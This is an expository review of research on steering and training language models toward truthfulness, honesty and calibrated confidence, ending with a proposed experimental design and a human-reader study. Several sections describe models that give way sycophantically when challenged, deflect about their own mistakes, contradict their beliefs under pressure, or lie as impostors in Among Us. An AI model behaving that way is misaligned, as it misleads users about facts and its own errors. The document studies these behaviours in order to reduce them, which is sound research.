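Steering a model toward hedges, citations or counterarguments improves its answers only as a side effect, if at all. Some researchers aim at truth directly by building steering vectors from true and false statements or from honest and dishonest answers. Others use records of which answers were right to correct a model's choices or teach it accurate confidence.

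### Vectors for truth

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced *inference-time intervention*. They trained probes to separate true answers from false ones using the outputs of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. As the model generated text, they shifted the outputs of the heads with the best-performing probes toward the "true" side. This raised scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that commonly mislead people.

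A model can score better on such a benchmark without getting better at judging what is true. Suppose 80 of 100 questions invite a popular misconception, and in the other 20 the popular belief is correct. A model that contradicts every popular belief gets 80 right, although it can't tell misconceptions from facts. A model can also raise its score by being cautious, if the grader accepts a refusal or "there is no clear evidence" because neither contains a false statement. To rule out these explanations, researchers would need to include enough true popular beliefs and count refusals separately.

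A truthful model should also keep a correct answer when a user questions it. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked small models TruthfulQA questions and then objected with phrases such as "are you sure?". They measured sycophancy as the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. To find a sycophancy direction, they trained probes to distinguish dialogues in which the model gave way from those in which it didn't. In Gemma-3-4B, they compared this direction with the truthful direction from inference-time intervention.

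Steering toward truth raised accuracy both before and after the objection but left the sycophancy rate unchanged. Steering away from sycophancy lowered the rate and hardly changed the accuracy of first answers. Accuracy after an objection can rise while the sycophancy rate stays the same if the model starts with more right answers. For example, a model that abandons 40% of its right answers keeps 30 if it started with 50, and 36 if it started with 60.

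The evidence for the sycophancy direction is weaker in Gemma than in the other model, Llama 3.2. The percentages in the main experiment fit a test set of 164 questions, which gives these counts:

| | Gemma, unsteered | Gemma, steered | Llama, unsteered | Llama, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 86 | 90 | 85 | 84 |
| Right at first, then wrong | 35 | 31 | 44 | 21 |
| Wrong at first, then right | 19 | 29 | 20 | 18 |
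| Right after the objection | 70 | 88 | 61 | 81 |

In Llama, steering halved the number of right answers the model abandoned. In Gemma, the drop from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90 could easily be due to chance, and more of the gain came from wrong answers the model corrected. Yet Genadi and colleagues compared the two directions in Gemma. Their conclusion that truthfulness and resistance to pressure are largely separate is plausible, but it needs a larger test.

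An instruction to stay truthful had much the same effect on Gemma as the truthful direction. The instruction raised first-answer accuracy from 52.4% to 62.8% and left the sycophancy rate at 40.7%. The experiments didn't measure confidence, so they can't show whether the steered models were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

### Honesty under pressure

An honesty vector comes from contrasting instructions, much like the persona vectors for skeptics and judges. For *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which a model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asked about it. They ran each scenario with two prompts that were identical except that one told the model to report truthfully and the other told it to deflect.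 They then trained a classifier on the resulting activations to find the honesty direction and a boundary between the honest and dishonest sides.

They then tested Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, Ren and colleagues' benchmark of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Steering | Honest answers on MASK | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
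| None | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Same push on every token | 77.1% | About 69% |
| Tokens on the dishonest side moved to a fixed point | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Tokens on the dishonest side moved in proportion to their distance from the boundary | 75.5% | 78.9% |

MASK checks whether a model's answers match its beliefs, so the large gain there doesn't show that the model knows more. Suppose a model believes that Kalai's dissertation dates from 2002, and a prompt pressures it to say 1999. If steering makes the model answer 2002, MASK counts the answer as honest, although the correct year is 2001. The score also doesn't depend on how sure the model was or how sure it sounded, so it can't show better calibration. On MMLU, which tests knowledge, accuracy fell with all three methods. Herbster and colleagues attribute the 16-point drop to the position of the boundary. In this model, much ordinary text falls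 on the dishonest side, so the method changes text that needs no correction.

The honesty vector did affect behaviour well beyond the scenarios used to build it. In the game *Among Us*, impostors lie to the other players, the crewmates. Steering only the impostors toward honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the fixed-point method and to 80% with the proportional one. The researchers attribute this to honesty, arguing that neither method measurably reduces the model's abilities. But the fixed-point method caused the 16-point drop on MMLU, so some of its gain may have come from impostors playing worse. The proportional method's result is therefore better evidence that honesty made the difference.

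Honesty-steered answers can also help a judge model detect manipulation, without being shown to a user. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) gave a language model an answer to assess for manipulation, together with an honesty-steered alternative. GPT-4.1's average AUROC for separating manipulative answers from ordinary ones rose from 0.893 to 0.946, but the smallest judge's pooled AUROC fell from 0.813 to 0.730. These figures measure how well the judge detects manipulation, not how well the model that wrote the answers detects its own errors.

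### Using activations to correct a choice

In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) aim at correctness more directly. On a multiple-choice question, the model assigns each option a probability p. The ideal correction would raise the right option's probability to 1 and lower the others to 0, so it is 1 − p for the right option and −p for each wrong one. CORAL trains a small neural network to predict these corrections from the model's activations. It then centres the predictions to sum to zero, adds them to the probabilities, sets any negative results to zero and rescales the results to sum to 1.

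For example, suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second option is right. The ideal corrections are −0.5, +0.7, −0.1 and −0.1. If the network predicts only −0.2, +0.2, 0 and 0, the probabilities become 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and the model chooses the right option. The sum of the squared ideal corrections is the Brier score for the question, so the training target rewards both accuracy and calibration. CORAL adjusts the final probabilities and not the activations, so it isn't activation steering in the usual sense.

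Miao and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 questions from two benchmarks and tested it on four others without retraining. The table shows their results averaged over three 7-billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 60.1% | 70.6% | 0.065 | 0.044 |
| HellaSwag | 78.4% | 81.9% | 0.303 | 0.083 |
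| OpenBookQA | 49.4% | 63.8% | 0.154 | 0.098 |
| Math-MC | 47.2% | 49.1% | 0.128 | 0.043 |

The paper summarises this as a 14% improvement in accuracy. That figure is relative to the starting level, and the absolute gain is about 7.6 percentage points. Gains were uneven across the benchmarks that supplied the training questions, with 13 to 17 points on RACE and less than two on CommonsenseQA. A separate network trained on MMLU gained one to three points on that benchmark.

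Making every probability less extreme can improve calibration, but it doesn't change which option ranks highest. The higher accuracy therefore shows that CORAL adds information about individual options. Transfer to new benchmarks suggests that much of this information comes from the model's activations, though CORAL's network may also have learned something about answering questions from its training labels. Part of the gain may arise because the unsteered model appears to score each option by the probability of its wording, which can penalise a right answer that is phrased unusually. Asking the model to choose a letter would be a useful comparison. The results cover only multiple-choice questions and don't include AUROC.

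The same experiments compared CORAL with inference-time intervention, which lowered MMLU accuracy by two to three points in all three models. This comparison is hard to trust because the figures are too regular. In every model, accuracy with the intervention was 96.2% of the unsteered accuracy on MMLU, 91.6% on HellaSwag and 61.4% on Math-MC. Measurements on three models would almost never agree so closely. CORAL's results don't show this pattern.

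### Why honest probabilities can earn the best score

A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the true probability. The Brier score is one. Suppose an answer has a probability η of being right and the model states p. The expected score is

η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the squared difference is zero only when p = η. The logarithmic rule, which gives a penalty of −ln p for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, is also proper, but the absolute gap between p and the outcome is not. The table shows the expected penalties when the true probability is 70%.

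| Stated confidence | Brier | Logarithmic | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.30 |

Both proper rules favour 70%, while the absolute gap rewards exaggeration. The logarithmic rule is especially harsh on near-certainty.

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting what information it has about whether its answers are right, but it doesn't supply that information. If a model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, it scores best by stating its average accuracy every time, like model B. If it can distinguish them, it scores better by doing what model C does. Training doesn't always achieve this, as with the Qwen model whose ECE fell without any rise in AUROC.

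### Training a model to state its confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3-8B to rate its confidence in its trivia answers from 0 to 10, with the logarithmic scoring rule as the reward. The researchers fixed each answer before the model rated it, so the training could not reward a change of answer.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used the Brier score instead. Their method takes the probability q_i that the model gives to each possible rating i from 0 to 100 and computes

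loss = Σ q_i × (z − i/100)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model gives a wrong answer and puts 60% on a rating of 90 and 40% on a rating of 20, the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.04, or about 0.50. Putting everything on 20 would reduce it to 0.04. Because the formula covers every rating, the model can learn to use ratings it would rarely have tried, which was the obstacle in the Qwen experiment. Training took 2,000 examples and about four minutes.

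In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to hedge in ordinary sentences. They sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions and converted the disagreement among each question's answers into one of five confidence levels. Larger models wrote sentences expressing that level of confidence, and Qwen learned to imitate those sentences.

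| Training and test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding Doubt, TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| Rewarding Doubt, MedQA (new to the model) | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 |
| Rewarding Doubt, CommonsenseQA (new) | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 |
| ConfTuner, Llama-3.1-8B, average of five sets | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5-7B, same sets | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
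| ConfTuner, Ministral-8B, same sets | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |
| Hedged sentences, SimpleQA | 0.778 | 0.755 | 0.479 | 0.577 |
| Hedged sentences, NQ-Open | 0.440 | 0.284 | 0.501 | 0.733 |

The TriviaQA result for Rewarding Doubt is the clearest success. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%, so only the confidence ratings improved, and they separated right answers from wrong ones far better than before. The trained ratings had an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.817 for a probe that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained on the model's activations. Training can evidently make the ratings reflect some of the information they ordinarily leave out. The improvement transferred only partly to the two new benchmarks. The AUROC on both was well below its level on TriviaQA, and the ECE didn't improve on CommonsenseQA.

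ConfTuner's averages obscure at least one less useful result, in which calibration improved but confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On StrategyQA, Ministral's ECE fell from 0.281 to 0.182 while its AUROC stayed at about 0.51, close to chance. More encouragingly, training on numerical confidence also helped when Li and colleagues asked the Llama model to express its uncertainty in words. After GPT-4o converted the wording into probabilities, the average AUROC was 0.682, compared with 0.624 for the untrained model.

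Training on hedged sentences worked much less consistently. On SimpleQA, the untrained Qwen model did better than the trained one on both measures when a prompt told it to hedge if uncertain, with an ECE of 0.715 and an AUROC of 0.663. Two weaknesses in the training method may explain this. First, it bases confidence levels on how much answers disagree, so it teaches the model to sound sure of an error that it repeats every time. Second, the prompt for the larger models supplied the correct answer and asked them to express it at every confidence level except complete uncertainty, which called for a refusal. Apart from these refusals, hedged answers in the training text were therefore as likely to be right as confident ones, so Qwen could learn which questions call for a hedge but not which answers do.

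Some of the improvement might also come from refusals, which Tao and colleagues count as zero confidence when they compute AUROC and leave out when they compute ECE. They don't report accuracy or refusal rates in their comparison of the trained and untrained models.

### Adding doubt to a finished answer

Retraining isn't the only way to put calibrated doubt into words. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the original model alone and rewrite its answer afterwards:

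1. They estimate the model's confidence, for example from agreement among 20 sampled answers.
2. They correct the estimate with a formula fitted to questions whose answers they know.
3. They look up hedging phrases that convey roughly the corrected confidence.
4. Another language model rewrites the answer using those phrases.

For instance, if 18 of 20 samples agree, the initial estimate is 90%. If answers with that much agreement have been right only about 65% of the time, the formula lowers the estimate to about 65%, and the rewritten answer might contain "probably".

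The method reduced the ECE of the wording by 45–59% on three benchmarks with agreement as the signal. The reduction was 30–62% when Yeh and colleagues fitted the formula on one benchmark and used it on another. The method also did better than prompting the model to hedge.

The correction formula adjusts all the estimates along a smooth curve, so it normally preserves their order. The method can improve discrimination only if agreement among samples separates right from wrong better than the original wording did. It can't improve accuracy, because the rewriting is supposed to keep the factual content.

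The test also favours the method, because the three language models that stood in for readers had earlier scored the hedging phrases in the lookup list. The system therefore chose phrases using scores from the same models that later judged them. Yeh and colleagues checked the models against human ratings of hedges, but they didn't test whether people understand the rewritten answers as intended. The experiments with Japanese speakers suggest that "probably" may convey different levels of confidence to different groups.

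### What each method learns from

| Method | Signal | Accuracy | Calibration and discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful direction | True and false answers | Rose on TruthfulQA | Not measured |
| Sycophancy direction | Giving way or holding firm | Rose after objections | Not measured |
| Honesty vector | Instructions to report or deflect | Fell on MMLU | Not measured |
| CORAL | Which option is right | Rose | ECE fell, AUROC not reported |
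| Rewarding Doubt | Whether the model's answer is right | Stable | AUROC rose on all three sets, ECE fell on two |
| ConfTuner | Whether the model's answer is right | Not a training target | Both improved on average |
| Hedged sentences | Disagreement among answers | Not reported | Both improved, but little on SimpleQA |
| Rewriting | Disagreement, corrected with known answers | Not a target | ECE fell, AUROC missing from the main results |

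The most convincing gains in discrimination came from training models on whether their own answers were right. These gains don't show that training is always better than steering, because the probe-guided confidence steering described earlier also used correct and incorrect attempts, and it made stated confidence follow question difficulty. Honesty vectors capture only how truthful reporting differs from deflection, so there is little reason to expect them to reveal which sincere beliefs are mistaken.

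Calibration training, by contrast, rewards accurate confidence on ordinary questions, where the prompt gives the model no reason to mislead. A model with excellent calibration on TriviaQA might still contradict its beliefs, with high stated confidence, when a prompt pressures it to. None of these experiments tested a calibration-trained model on MASK or measured the calibration of a model steered toward honesty.

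## How can a test show whether steering added information about correctness?

The steering experiments described so far each lacked at least one control that would show whether the hedges were better placed or only more frequent. Ji and colleagues compared their hedging vector with random vectors, but not with adding hedges to the model's ordinary answers. Miao and Ungar compared their method with a prompting method but didn't report AUROC. Nikas and colleagues used the most careful statistics, but steered toward ambiguity and mainly measured answer probabilities rather than wording.

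The design proposed here combines these controls in one experiment. Researchers have used most of its parts before, though apparently never all together. It uses hedges as the marker, but much of it would also work for citations or counterarguments.

### An example with 1,000 answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. Without steering, it hedges 200 answers. The table compares two ways of adding 400 hedges without changing the answers.

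| | Unsteered | Hedges added at random | Hedges added where the model is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 800 (520 right) | 400 (260 right) | 400 (340 right) |
| Hedged answers | 200 (80 right) | 600 (340 right) | 600 (260 right) |
| Accuracy of confident answers | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| Accuracy of hedged answers | 40% | 57% | 43% |
| Gap | 25 points | 8 points | 42 points |
| Confident errors | 280 | 140 | 60 |
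| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

Accuracy is 60% in all three columns, and the last two have the same number of hedges, so you can't distinguish those two by either figure. They differ in which answers gained a hedge. The 400 answers that gained one were right 65% of the time when the hedges were added at random and 45% of the time when they were added where the model was weak.

Random hedges halve the number of confident errors, a larger relative drop than the 30% that Ji and colleagues report. But they also make the wording less informative, because the 400 new hedges are mixed in with the 200 that carried some information. A drop in confident errors is therefore evidence of better-placed hedges only if it is larger than the same number of random hedges would produce.

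ECE can mislead in the same way, because it can improve even when hedges are placed at random. Suppose readers take a confident answer to be 90% likely to be right and a hedged one 50%. ECE is then 0.22 without steering, 0.14 with random hedges and 0.06 with well-placed ones. Random hedges also improve the Brier score, from 0.282 to 0.266, because these readers trusted the model too much.

To remove this effect, researchers can *recalibrate* every version of the model, including the unsteered one. They measure how often confident answers and hedged answers are right on a separate set of questions, then use those rates as the stated probabilities. In the example, the recalibrated Brier score is 0.230 without steering, 0.238 with random hedges and 0.198 with well-placed ones. The apparent benefit of random hedges is gone, but well-placed hedges still improve the score.

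Nikas and colleagues made this comparison using the probabilities that seven models assigned to their answers. They used a score that combines calibration with how useful the confidence is for decisions. After they recalibrated both the steered and unsteered models, the gain from steering remained in only one of the seven.

### Safeguards from eyewitness research

In 1990, the psychologists Wells and Luus compared a police lineup to an experiment, with the officer as experimenter and the witness as subject. Wixted and Wells explain that the comparison was a way to bring laboratory safeguards into police work. The same safeguards, with some changes, suit a test of steering.

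Researchers should first run the model without steering and save its answer, its expressed confidence and a measure of its internal uncertainty. This gives them a fixed set of answers, so they can check which ones the model hedges on when steered. Police should similarly record a witness's confidence before anyone can influence it, but a language model can start afresh on every run, so its memory doesn't need the same protection.

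This matters because steering can widen the gap by damaging answers. Suppose steering adds hedges at random, as in the second column, and also turns 60 of the 340 right answers with hedges into wrong ones. The accuracy of hedged answers falls from 57% to 47%, and the gap grows from 8 points to 18, although the hedges are no better placed. Overall accuracy falls to 54%, which is a warning sign. Checking the steered hedges against the recorded answers would show that their placement had not improved, since the gap would still be 8 points.

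Researchers should also repeat the unsteered run, because a model's answers can vary between runs. Ji and colleagues generated the main answer at a low *temperature*, which makes the model's choice of words less random, and measured uncertainty from samples generated at a high one. A second unsteered run at the same temperature as the first would show how many answers change without steering.

Graders should not know which version of the model wrote an answer. Even without a label, an answer full of hedges like "perhaps" reveals which version wrote it, so one grader should compare the answer with its hedges removed to the correct one. Another grader should rate how much doubt the full wording expresses, without seeing the correct answer.

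If a single model judges both correctness and hedging, it can create a gap where none exists. Suppose it marks 10% of hedged correct answers as wrong. With random hedges, the gap would then appear to be 14 points instead of 8. Researchers can detect this bias by giving the model the same answers with and without hedges and counting how often its verdict changes.

Yeh and colleagues partly separated the two jobs by having GPT-OSS-20B judge correctness and three other models rate how confident the wording sounded. But GPT-OSS-20B also rewrote the answers to add hedges, and all four judges were among the five models whose answers they assessed. Ji and colleagues recognised a related problem in their own method, which used a language model both to choose the examples for their hedging vector and to measure its effect. They checked their results by extracting the vector in a different way.

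The test should also include questions without an answer. SQuAD 2.0, one of the benchmarks that Yeh and colleagues used, has questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. Questions about invented people would serve the same purpose. If steering makes hedges 40 points more common on both answerable and unanswerable questions, it hasn't helped the model recognise which questions it can't answer.

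Researchers should report the results for unanswerable questions separately. Invented names may be easy for a model to spot, so including these questions could raise AUROC even if the hedges on ordinary questions were no better. Every version of the model should get the same warning that some questions may have no answer. Witnesses at a lineup hear a similar warning, but Quinlivan and colleagues found that it lost most of its effect if someone had earlier suggested that the culprit would be there. The rest of the prompt therefore shouldn't imply that an answer exists.

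Multiple-choice questions also need to be checked for options that reveal the answer. A model given the options without the question should do no better than chance. If it does better, something about the right options distinguishes them from the wrong ones, and success on those questions is weaker evidence of knowledge.

Finally, researchers should complement AUROC by plotting accuracy at each level of expressed confidence, from unhedged answers down to "I'm not sure". *Lineup fairness* likewise uses one analysis to measure how well a lineup procedure discriminates and another to determine how far to trust a witness with a given level of confidence.

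Using many levels of confidence requires a lot of data. *The effect of pre-event instructions on eyewitness identification* started with seven levels and had to merge them into three to get enough responses in each. If answers at one level are right about 65% of the time, it takes about 350 of them to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points. Wixted and Mickes also used three levels, and three would be a sensible starting point for hedges.

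### Six versions of the model

Every question should go through six versions of the model, which experimenters call *arms*.

| Arm | Explanation it helps to test | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | The model's ordinary hedges were already as informative | All four steering and rewriting experiments named here |
| Uniform steering | Steering needs no estimate for each question | Ji and colleagues, Miao and Ungar |
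| Random vectors of equal size | Any disturbance of the activations would do | Ji and colleagues |
| A prompt asking for hedges | A request in words works as well | Yeh and colleagues |
| Unsteered answers rewritten with hedges | The added words account for the whole effect | Yeh and colleagues |
| Question-specific steering | Steering works only with an estimate of which answers are doubtful | Ji and colleagues, Miao and Ungar |

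The random vectors should have the same length as the hedging vector, act on the same layers and tokens, and match its strength on each question. With 20 random vectors, a simple test is whether the hedging vector comes first among the 21. If it were no more effective than a random one, it would have only a 1 in 21 chance, or about 4.8%, of doing so.

Nikas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B with a penalty on changes to its activations outside a few directions linked to ambiguity. On open-ended questions, a smoothed version of ECE fell from 0.543 to 0.090. When they used random directions as a control, it fell to 0.136. So about 90% of the improvement didn't depend on the directions being linked to ambiguity.

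In the rewriting arm, another model adds hedges to the recorded answers without changing their factual claims. This arm should have two versions. In the first, the model adds hedges to randomly chosen answers, as in the second column of the example. If uniform steering does no better than this version at the same rate of hedging, it has changed only the appearance of the answers.

In the second version, rewriting adds hedges to the answers that a probe or some other estimate marks as doubtful. Question-specific steering should use the same estimates. If rewriting then does as well as steering, the benefit comes from the estimates, and there is little reason to intervene in the activations.

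Rewriting can accidentally change an answer. Yeh and colleagues checked for this with a model that estimates whether one text implies another, and gave half credit when the two texts neither implied nor contradicted each other. This test is lenient because a rewrite that drops the answer could earn half credit. For short factual questions, researchers could require the final answer to stay the same.

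A test of question-specific steering also needs a control that shuffles the steering strengths among the questions, so that each question gets a strength meant for another. If the hedges still separate right answers from wrong ones just as well, the estimates used to set the strengths weren't responsible for the separation.

The prompt arm should use an instruction to produce the same marker, such as hedging language when the model is unsure. If a prompt did better than uniform steering, it would be an easier way to bring out the model's uncertainty, and it would also work on models whose activations researchers can't access.

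### A final answer to every question

After each free response, researchers should ask the model for one short final answer and not allow it to refuse. They should score accuracy on these forced answers and count hedges and refusals in the free responses. Otherwise, a model can appear to improve by refusing more questions, as Llama-3.1-8B did under Ji and colleagues' steering.

The forced question must come after the free response, because the forced question implies that an answer exists. When calculating AUROC, researchers can treat a refusal as the lowest confidence in the forced answer, so that every answerable question still counts.

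Some responses will still lack a valid answer or a valid confidence rating. Nikas and colleagues scored these as wrong answers given with maximum confidence. This rule prevents a method from improving its score by skipping hard questions, but it also makes formatting mistakes look like overconfidence. Formatting mistakes were especially common in one of their fine-tuned Llama models, so a test should report them separately.

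Researchers could ask for the final answer twice, once with the vector still active and once with it switched off but the steered text still in view. If accuracy changes only while the vector is active, the vector is altering the choice directly. If accuracy also changes with the vector off, the steered text is enough to change the model's answers. Miao and Ungar found that steering during problem-solving lowered accuracy, but that result can't separate these two effects.

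### Equal hedging and equal length

The gap between confident and hedged answers depends partly on how many answers carry a hedge. In the example, the unsteered model hedges 20% of its answers and the other two versions hedge 60%, so the fairest comparison is between those two. Researchers should use separate questions to choose steering strengths and prompts that make the versions hedge about equally often. They could also repeat the test at several rates of hedging, since one method may do better when hedges are rare and another when they are common.

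Random vectors are an exception because they hardly change the wording, as Ji and colleagues found. Making them strong enough to produce as many hedges might ruin the answers, so it makes more sense to match them on size.

The arms should also produce answers of similar length, because extra text gives a model more room to work out an answer and may affect how a grader judges the wording. Researchers could set a common length limit or add neutral sentences to the rewritten answers. They shouldn't discard long answers afterwards to equalise length. Hard questions may get longer answers, so this could leave one arm with an easier test.

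### How certain is the difference?

Because every arm answers the same questions, researchers can compare them question by question. A *paired bootstrap* uses this to estimate how much the result might vary with a different sample of questions:

1. Draw 1,000 questions from the original 1,000 at random, allowing repeats.
2. For each question drawn, keep the results from all the arms together.
3. Calculate the gap in each arm and the difference between the arms.
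4. Repeat this 5,000 times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

In the example, the gap with well-placed hedges is 33 points larger than with random ones (interval about 26 to 41) and 17 points larger than in the unsteered model (interval about 9 to 24). The intervals come from a standard approximation to the bootstrap that assumes the random hedges fall independently of the well-placed ones.

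If a model answers each question several times, the resampling must keep all its answers to the same question together, because we learn much less about a model from fifty answers to one question than from one answer to each of fifty questions. Nikas and colleagues did this with their 20 predictions for each question in TruthfulQA.

Pairing is especially helpful for measuring changes in accuracy. Suppose steering raises accuracy from 60% to 63%. If each arm answered different questions, the experiment would need about 4,100 questions per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% level. If both arms answer the same questions and 10% of the answers switch between right and wrong, about 870 questions are enough.

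The same reasoning gives an approximate sample size for the gap. With 1,000 questions, the difference in gap between well-placed and random hedges has a standard error of about 3.8 points. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, so to detect a difference of d points it needs roughly

n = 1,000 × (2.8 × 3.8 / d)²

The test needs about 1,100 questions for a 10-point difference and 4,500 for a 5-point one. The standard error depends on the model and on how often it hedges, so researchers should estimate it from a small pilot and use that estimate to calculate how many questions they need.

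Testing many outcomes also raises the chance of a false finding. Nikas and colleagues used *permutation tests*, which repeatedly swap the steered and unsteered results on randomly chosen questions to estimate how large a difference chance alone can produce. They adjusted for nine comparisons (three measures on three datasets), but did so separately for each combination of seven models and two ways of measuring confidence, which gives 14 sets of tests for steering alone. If steering had no effect and the sets were independent, the chance of at least one significant result could be as high as 51%.

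The simplest protection is for researchers to choose one main comparison in advance. For uniform steering, a good choice would be the AUROC of the steered answers minus the AUROC of the answers rewritten with random hedges at the same rate. They could still report the other comparisons but should treat them as less certain.

### Separate questions and new subjects

Researchers also have to choose a layer, a vector and a steering strength, and they must not use the test questions to do it. Nikas and colleagues tried 11 strengths with five vectors, or 55 combinations. Suppose none had a real effect, and each measured change in the gap had a standard error of 4 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 55 would appear to widen the gap by about 9 points. Neighbouring strengths give similar results, so the bias would be smaller, but it could still be larger than a real effect.

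Nikas and colleagues avoided this by choosing the settings on other questions. For Llama-3.3-70B's answer probabilities, they chose the largest strength they tried, twice the length of a typical activation, so the best setting may lie outside the range they tested. Steering this strongly could also make the answers worse, which is another reason to measure accuracy on the final test.

A complete test needs separate sets of questions for building the vector, for choosing the settings and recalibrating, and for the final comparison. At least some of the final questions should come from subjects not used in the earlier stages. For example, researchers could build the vector with history questions, choose its strength with geography questions, and test it on medicine and law.

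Earlier experiments show that a vector's effect on wording can transfer between datasets. Ji and colleagues applied a vector built from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, and confident errors fell to 26.2%, the same as with NQ-Open's own vector. On PopQA, they fell to 22.4%, compared with 21.6% with PopQA's own vector. But the steering strengths still came from uncertainty measured on the new questions, so these results don't show that the vector itself carried information about which answers were wrong.

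Miao and Ungar's results have a similar limit. A vector built from maths problems could move Mistral's average stated confidence on MMLU to anywhere between 8% and 86%, so control over stated confidence transferred, but they measured the improvement in calibration only on maths.

A lower ECE on a new subject is also weak evidence, since generally lowering confidence reduces ECE wherever a model is overconfident. Yeh and colleagues found that a correction fitted on TruthfulQA reduced ECE on MMLU by 62%, while one fitted on MMLU reduced it by only 50%. They explain that models can be more consistently overconfident on one benchmark than on another, so fitting on the first produces a stronger correction. AUROC and the gap between confident and hedged answers are better measures of transfer, because a constant shift in confidence doesn't improve them.

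The final test should vary the wording of the prompt as well as the subject. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites evidence that steering vectors often work less well when the prompt changes. In its own experiments, seven kinds of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well on average. Success with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a vector has isolated the model's uncertainty.

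Researchers should report the results for each subject as well as the average, since a gain in medicine could hide a loss in law. To draw conclusions about subjects they didn't test, they should resample whole subjects as well as questions in the bootstrap. Even thousands of questions from only two or three subjects can't show how much the effect would vary across other subjects.

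## How can a test show whether people are helped or only reassured?

Better-placed hedges don't help readers who ignore them or have no better source to turn to, while even random hedges can help readers who trust a model too much. To find out how steering affects readers, researchers need to show people the answers and record what they do.

### The experiment

Researchers can reuse answers from the model test, since they already know which are right. They would randomly assign each participant to one of five groups. Four groups would each see one kind of AI answer: unsteered, unsteered but rewritten with random hedges, uniformly steered, or steered with question-specific steering. The last three kinds should hedge about equally often. The fifth group would answer the questions without an AI.

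Each participant stays in one group, because the meaning of a hedge depends on how often the speaker hedges. Neither the participants nor the staff who deal with them know which model wrote an answer or whether it is right. Participants also shouldn't be able to work out how many answers are wrong. Smalarz (2015), in *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements*, showed each evaluator two accurate witnesses and two mistaken ones. To discourage strategic guessing, she told evaluators to expect five witnesses, any number of whom might be right.

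For each answer, the researchers record four things:

- **Trust:** a rating of how trustworthy the answer seems.
- **Acceptance:** whether the participant would rely on the answer.
- **Checking:** whether the participant opens a source or searches the web, and for how long.
- **Final decision:** the answer the participant submits, and how confident they are in it.

### Why average trust is the wrong outcome

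In the earlier example, a model answered 1,000 questions and got 600 right. Suppose people accept 90% of its confident answers and 50% of its hedged ones. Without steering, 520 of the right answers are confident and 80 are hedged, so people accept 468 + 40 = 508 of them. The table gives the other results.

| | Unsteered | Random hedges | Informative hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 600) | 508 | 404 | 436 |
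| Wrong answers accepted (of 400) | 312 | 256 | 224 |
| Share of all answers accepted | 82% | 66% | 66% |
| Acceptance gap | 7 points | 3 points | 17 points |

The *acceptance gap* is the share of right answers people accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. It is five times as large with informative hedges as with random ones, although people accept 66% of answers in both cases. An average trust rating would probably not show the difference either, and the unsteered model would score higher on it.

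If people respond only to the wording, the gap is a product of two differences:

gap = (acceptance of confident answers − acceptance of hedged answers) × (share of right answers that are confident − share of wrong answers that are confident)

For informative hedges, this is (90% − 50%) × (57% − 15%), or about 17 points. The first difference depends on the readers and the second on the model, much like cue use and cue validity in the lens model. A small gap could therefore mean that the hedges are uninformative or that readers pay little attention to them. Comparing the model test with the human experiment shows which explanation applies.

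The experiment with the fictional model Theta shows how misleading averages can be. These figures come from the agreement rates that Kim and colleagues reported:

| Theta's response | Average agreement | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 72.7% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 80.5% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 70.8% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 78.4% | +3.0 points |

Responses with only sources had the lowest average agreement but the best gap. People's ratings of the responses were no better a guide than average agreement. On a seven-point scale for how well a response justified its answer, responses with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when Theta was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

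Averages were also misleading in Smalarz and Wells's 2014 experiment on witness feedback. Confirming feedback raised evaluators' average belief in the witnesses from 53% to about 63%, but the gap in belief between accurate and mistaken witnesses fell from 34 points to almost nothing.

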